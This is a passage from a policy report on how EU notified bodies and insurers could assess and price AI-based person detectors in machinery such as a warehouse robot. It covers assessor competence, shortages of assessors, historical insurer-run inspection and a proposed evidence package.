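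The Machinery Regulation would make such a plan difficult to use. A planned change does not count as a substantial modification, but any change to a certified type that may affect its conformity still needs additional approval. The delegated acts probably cannot remove this approval requirement, because they may only add requirements to Annex III and this one is in Annex VII. A notified body might be able to certify a type whose description includes a range of future versions, but the Regulation does not mention this option.

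If lawmakers allow advance approval, the person detector would be a better place to start than the picking policy. An independent body could keep a set of test recordings secret, run each new version of the detector on them and block the release of any version that missed a person in the most dangerous scenes. Testing the picking policy would require a robot, shelves and several days for each update.

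## Who is able to judge the evidence, and could the two share the work?

Testing a retrained detector is useful only if the examiner understands how trained networks fail. The examiner has to recognize that a detector can miss fewer people overall and still have a new blind spot, or that nine consecutive camera frames are not nine independent chances to see a worker. Machinery assessors have traditionally needed to know about guards, brakes and circuits, and underwriters about claims, but both now also need people who can judge a neural network.

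### How many bodies can assess a learned safety function?

The European Commission's NANDO database lists every notified body, the product categories it may assess, and the laws under which it may assess them. A body that may certify metal presses, for example, cannot certify the warehouse robot's person detector unless its designation also covers item 6.

TÜV SÜD says it was the first body listed under the Machinery Regulation. Machinery Market's *TÜV Rheinland officially recognised by EU as ‘Notified Body’* (2025) reported TÜV Rheinland's recognition in April 2025 but did not specify whether it covers items 5 and 6. Intertek had obtained its accreditation and expected to be listed in the second half of December 2025. Before a workshop in May 2026, EA, the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, wrote only that the database contained "several" bodies. There is no known published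 total of bodies listed under the Regulation, or of those covering items 5 and 6, so a maker has to look up each body's scope.

Accreditation bodies check whether assessors are competent. INAB, Ireland's accreditation body, explains its procedure in *Arrangements for bodies transitioning to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2024). An assessor that wants to certify high-risk machinery must apply to extend its scope of accreditation and undergo an on-site assessment. INAB then checks whether the assessor can judge its own competence and accept only work it can handle. This is sensible because no accreditor can foresee every kind of learned safety function, but it relies on assessors to recognise what they don't know.

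Accreditors also have no harmonised standard for testing bodies that assess AI. Citing an explanation given at the Commission's expert group, ETUC, the European trade union confederation, says accreditors instead review a body's procedures against the state of the art, check that its staff are competent, have it demonstrate its methods on test models, and gather information from makers that use AI. ETUC considers these checks reason enough not to wait for standards. Several industry associations, however, warned in a joint paper, *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), that notified bodies and authorities would interpret the new rules differently, leading to different levels of safety across the EU.

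A common test would show who is able to judge the evidence. In other fields, accreditors already use proficiency tests, in which several laboratories measure the same sample. Here they could give every applicant the same person detector, deliberately trained to overlook people carrying boxes. Applicants that don't find this fault would probably miss real faults too.

### The competence test in sheet 514

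The notified bodies set themselves a more specific requirement through the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery. Under its sheet CNB/M/00.514, a body that assesses items 5 and 6 must comply with four paragraphs of Article 31 of the AI Act but does not need full designation under that Act.

To ensure independence, paragraphs 4 and 5 bar the body from having ties to the AI system's provider or that provider's competitors, and from helping to design or market such systems. Paragraph 10 requires professional integrity and competence. Paragraph 11 is the most useful for judging a detector, because it requires permanent access to enough staff with experience of the relevant types of AI, data and legal requirements. The body must also know enough to evaluate work it outsources. However, the paragraph sets no minimum number of specialists and requires no examination, so a body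 with one good machine-learning engineer might pass.

According to the sheet, one notified body would be enough for both machinery and AI. When Ireland asked in April 2025 whether makers would need a separate body for each, nobody could yet give a definite answer, according to the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025).

The sheet's legal basis was Article 43(3) of the AI Act, which stopped applying to machinery in July 2026. The coordination group's May 2026 collection still contained the November 2025 version, and no later revision is publicly known.

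The full text of the amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not fill the gap. Article 31 is not among the AI Act rules that the Commission must carry over to machinery. The delegated acts will amend the Machinery Regulation's annex on machines, but the rules for notified bodies are elsewhere in that regulation. Those rules still require competent staff but don't mention AI.

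A machinery assessor cannot get an AI Act designation for machinery either. The amendment created codes for what an AI notified body may assess, and none of the eleven for product laws covers machinery. Separate codes cover AI technologies, including one for systems that process images and video. A body designated for AI in lifts that also held the image code would have some relevant experience, but its designation would not cover the robot. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from a German organisation for occupational safety in standardisation, describes the move of machinery as a short-notice amendment, which may be why the rules for assessors fit machinery so poorly.

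Accreditors can still ask for the four paragraphs as good practice, and a maker can ask a notified body who will examine its network, since the work might go to a subcontractor. The machine builders' federation VDMA wants bodies to tell makers about subcontracting in advance and report it in NANDO. Underwriters would benefit from this information too, because a certificate is less informative if nobody knows who judged the most difficult part.

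Cooperation among the bodies on AI also seems limited. In April 2025 a working group on AI was due to become either a new specialist group or an extra task for the existing group on safety components. The directory dated February 2026 listed thirteen specialist groups, for subjects such as woodworking machines and refuse lorries, but none for AI. Three groups had no convenor. The group for full quality assurance, the procedure that may best suit frequent retraining, had a temporary convenor.

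### The shortage of medical-device assessors

The EU has run short of notified bodies before. Stricter rules for medical devices took effect in May 2021, and bodies needed a new designation to certify devices under them. By October 2022, makers had submitted 8,120 applications for new certificates and the bodies had issued 1,990. Almost 23,000 old certificates were due to expire by May 2024, so the Commission proposed extending the deadline in January 2023. Lawmakers postponed it to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for others.

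The number of bodies grew only slowly. Citeline's *Commission Predicts 43 Notified Bodies Under MDR And 12 Under IVDR* reported a forecast, made after the deadlines had changed, of 43 bodies for medical devices but only 12 for laboratory diagnostics such as blood tests. A reasonable total can therefore include too few bodies in one category, and the same concern applies to items 5 and 6. Established bodies also need time to adapt. Taylor (2026), in *Euro Roundup*, reports that Team-NB, the association of medical-device bodies, considered the timetable for the next round of changes too short.

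The comparison is only partly valid. Medical-device makers had thousands of products on sale that needed new certificates by a fixed date, whereas machinery certificates under the old Directive remain valid until they expire. Learned safety functions are also new, and at the April 2025 meeting the European standards organisations' representative said that AI-based safety systems did not appear to be used in many machines. If the narrow reading of "self-evolving" prevails, notified bodies will receive even fewer applications.

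But some applications will come from makers of machines without AI. The European Commission told its expert group in April 2026 that machines in Part B of the list, such as saws and presses, may need a notified body if harmonised standards do not cover their digital elements. The maker of the warehouse robot could wait behind makers of conventional machines whose standards are late.

Europe is also more likely to run short of specialists than of organisations. Suppose 300 detectors a year need certificates, and each takes a specialist 60 working days. At 200 working days a year, Europe would need 90 specialists. If each certified detector gets four updates a year and each update takes 10 days to review, 600 certified detectors would require another 120 specialists. These figures are invented, but they show that updates can soon require more work than first certificates.

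Assessing medical devices will need many of the same people. DEKRA companies, for example, appear both in Team-NB's *Member list on August 4th, 2026* (2026) and in the directory of machinery bodies. The AI Act's duties for AI in medical devices begin in August 2028, when the new AI requirements for machinery are also due.

National authorities are supposed to find unsafe products that assessors let through, but they can't make up for a shortage. The Commission told the April 2026 meeting that these authorities lack the resources to enforce product law adequately.

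### What an insurer can judge for itself

Industrial insurers employ risk engineers, who visit customers to inspect equipment such as sprinklers and machine guards. At the warehouse, a risk engineer could check, for example, whether the aisles are as wide as the robot's maker assumed, whether staff keep the cameras clean, and whether opening the cleaners' gate stops the robots. An actuary could check the confidence interval around 2 failures in 500 trials. But neither would necessarily ask whether the trials involved 500 different people or the same ten people repeatedly.

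No insurer is known to have disclosed how many of its staff can evaluate an AI-driven robot. Munich Re does its own evaluations, but the known ones are of software. PICC's joint check-ups bring in expertise but let makers help examine their own products. Other insurers pay outside firms to judge the evidence. Armilla, a Canadian company, tests AI models and arranges insurance for them through Lloyd's of London, again mainly for software.

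Cost explains much of this. In the earlier pricing example, only 30,000 dollars of the yearly premium for 200 warehouse robots covered the insurer's expenses and profit. An expert review of the detector for 40,000 dollars would exceed that amount. If the insurer covered forty such customers with the same detector, the review would cost 1,000 dollars per customer. An insurer with only one or two such customers will therefore probably rely on the certificate, even though it does not include the failure rate.

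### Insurers that inspect and test machines

Insurers solved this problem for steam boilers by employing their own inspectors. In 1866, when boiler explosions were common, engineers and businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. It sold regular inspections together with insurance, and much of the premium paid for the inspectors. American states later made boiler inspections compulsory. Many of them accept reports from insurers' inspectors who have passed an examination and hold a commission from the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, so one visit can satisfy both the state and the insurer.

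Boilers are easier to inspect than detectors. An inspector can measure the thickness of a boiler's steel, and the boiler will be much the same the following month. A detector's blind spots can't be measured with a gauge, and an update can change them. But the same licensing method could work for robots. A state could examine insurers' inspectors who check robots, then accept their reports on matters such as the gate, the cameras and the installed software version.

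Underwriters Laboratories began as a way for insurers to share the cost of testing, so no single insurer had to pay for tests that its competitors could use for free. Fire insurers sent the engineer William Merrill to inspect electrical installations at the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago, and in 1894 he set up a laboratory with their support. It tested products and published lists of those that passed, which both insurers and city inspectors could use. Over time, manufacturers' fees replaced the insurers' money.

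In Germany, some insurers are already notified bodies for machinery. The statutory accident insurers pay for injuries at work and also run test centres, so the same system can certify a machine and pay when it injures a worker. According to the coordination group's directory, one of these insurers leads the European group on meat-processing machines, and test centres from their DGUV Test network lead the groups on refuse vehicles, vehicle lifts and protective structures for drivers.

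These insurers would be well placed to assess the warehouse robot's detector if they had the specialists and the designation for item 6. Their accident records could show how often cleaners kneel near moving machines. But they cover only injuries at work. An ordinary liability insurer would still have to judge the risk to a visiting customer, and the maker's insurer would have to judge the risk of a defect claim.

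### Licensed verifiers, voluntary marks and AIUC-1

The CSIS report on insurers' retreat from AI proposes licensed independent verifiers, whose assessments insurers could use. European notified bodies are already similar, since they are private assessors authorised by a state. The proposal would change more in the United States, where the warehouse robot needs no outside assessment. In Europe, a licensed verifier could examine the picking policy, which a notified body does not assess. Its licence could require it to give insurers the failure rates as well as the verdict.

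The authority would also have to know when to withdraw a licence. It might do so if robots approved by a particular verifier injured people unusually often, but Europe's accident data are too poor to show this reliably. A contractor analysing accidents with high-risk machinery for the Commission reported inconsistent national data, few details and different reporting methods. Members of the expert group also wanted to know whether the machine was at fault in each accident. Without that information, a verifier could lose its licence over accidents caused by careless drivers in its customers' warehouses.

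TÜV SÜD already offers a voluntary mark for low-risk AI, which the law does not require anyone to assess. A similar mark might suit the picking policy if the examiner tested how often the policy drops boxes and published the result. However, the value of a voluntary mark depends on its criteria, and a buyer could easily assume that a mark for careful picking also covers the stop.

AIUC-1 is a standard linked directly to insurance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, developed it for software agents, such as programs that answer customers and issue refunds. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An outside auditor checks the developer's controls, and testers attack the agent at least every three months. Good results can help the developer obtain insurance.

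AIUC-1's schedule would suit a robot whose maker retrains its detector every few months, but most of its other content would not. A software agent can leak a customer's address or promise a refund that doesn't exist, and testers can try thousands of conversations with it in a day. The warehouse robot can break someone's wrist, and testing its arms takes a real robot, real shelves and a lot of time. A robot version would need to cover stopping distances, contact forces, the number of different people in the trials and the hours the robot worked near staff. It could keep AIUC-1's tests for hostile instructions if the maker added a language model that takes requests from staff.

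### Assessors paid by the maker

All these arrangements share a weakness if the maker chooses and pays the assessor. A strict assessor may lose customers to a lenient one, even if the law forbids linking pay to results. TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone until the authorities intervened in 2010. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty under the old medical-device rules to make surprise visits or test the devices itself, although it had to act on evidence of a problem. The company deceived its auditors, but the case shows how little a paid assessor may find when it mostly looks at what the maker chooses to present.

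Assessors also try to influence the rules they apply. In a German lobby register entry, *Auslegung und Umsetzung der Maschinen-Verordnung (EU) 2023/1230 im Sinne der Benannten Stellen* (2024), TÜV-Verband, the association of TÜV companies, seeks a workable interpretation of the Machinery Regulation on behalf of notified bodies. This is legal and often useful, since assessors know which rules are impractical. But they also have an interest in how many products need their services.

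There is good experimental evidence that paying auditors differently can help. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The factories then reduced their pollution.

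The Machinery Regulation lets the maker choose its notified body, so assigning notified bodies at random for certificates would require a change in the law. Insurers could introduce random assignment themselves for voluntary tests. Each maker would pay a fixed fee into a fund, the fund would pick the laboratory at random, and a second laboratory would repeat one test in ten. Smoke readings are much easier to repeat than trials with people, but the detector's recorded approaches would be well suited to repeat testing.

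### What claims data miss

Insurers have a financial reason to find dangerous robots, because they pay for the injuries. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argue that insurers can sometimes regulate behaviour better than governments because they have this incentive and detailed information about losses. Abraham and Schwarcz (2022), in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, are much more sceptical about how far insurers can or will reduce risk.

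One problem is competition. If an insurer spends $40,000 to help a warehouse make its robots safer, a rival that spent nothing can offer the warehouse a lower premium at the next renewal. Customers may also prefer an insurer that asks fewer questions, so an underwriter who insists on 300 repeat trials for every red-team finding could lose the business to one who accepts a certificate.

The other problem is that a rare disaster may not show up in an insurer's record. An insurer that sold cover for ten years would have about a 90% chance of never seeing the shared software fault in the accumulation example, and a manager under pressure to grow might cut the price because the record was clean.

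The history of boiler insurance partly answers this objection, since customers were paying partly for inspections. Joint laboratories reduce the problem of competitors using the results without paying for them, and Germany's statutory accident insurers do not compete on price for members. Reinsurers take on risk from many insurers, so they have more reason to worry about a fault that many robots share. None of these arrangements produces evidence about a disaster that has never happened, so legal safety requirements must cover rare, severe failures even if insurers are satisfied. Insurers can contribute more on frequent losses, such as dropped boxes and bruised shins, because claims soon show whether a safety measure works.

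Sharing the work also creates a risk. If the assessor and all the insurers rely on one report, a mistake in it can lead to both a wrong certificate and underpriced policies. It would be safer to share the test data and let each user draw its own conclusions. An underwriter's expert who sees data from the individual trials could notice, for example, that all the people in them wore bright jackets, a detail that a summary might leave out.

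### An evidence package for the warehouse robot

Much of the evidence could still come from one set of documents. This proposal for the warehouse robot is based on what each user has to decide.

| Item | Content | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Version record | Detector version, release date and an archived copy | Both |
| Operating conditions | Lighting, aisle width, loads, speed, and who may enter | Both |
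| Trial results | Every approach and miss, with posture, clothing and light; number of different people; abandoned runs | Both |
| Red-team findings | Each scene, its cause, the fix and the repeat trials | Both |
| Physical measurements | Reaction time, braking distance, contact speed and force | Both |
| Encounters | How often people come near, with the hours covered | Both |
| Incidents | Injuries, near misses and missed people found on video, by version | Both |
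| Update plan | Tests for each new version, and who can stop the fleet | Both |
| Hardware reliability | PL d calculation, circuit diagrams and fault tests | Assessor |
| Training data and code | Sources of the images, known gaps, and the stop logic | Assessor |
| Site and contracts | The customer's layout and agreements on who pays for a loss | Underwriter |
| Cost of losses | Past claims, repair bills and legal costs | Underwriter |
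| Shared software | Other robots and customers that depend on the same detector | Underwriter |

Assessors and underwriters would use even the shared items differently. An assessor would use the encounter figures to convert failures per approach into failures per hour at the busiest site the maker allows, while an underwriter would replace those figures with the customer's own. Both would check the red-team findings for hazards that still have no remedy, but the underwriter would also ask how much each could cost.

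The package would also help after an accident. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes an imagined forklift whose emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. In that example, no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. For the warehouse robot, the version record and the archived detector would let an expert run the same scene again if someone had kept the camera images.

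The maker would have to agree to share the package, since it contains trade secrets and admissions that a claimant's lawyer could use against the maker. The maker could let the insurer's expert view the individual trials but not copy them, and send the underwriter a short summary. An independent laboratory should keep its secret test recordings out of the package.
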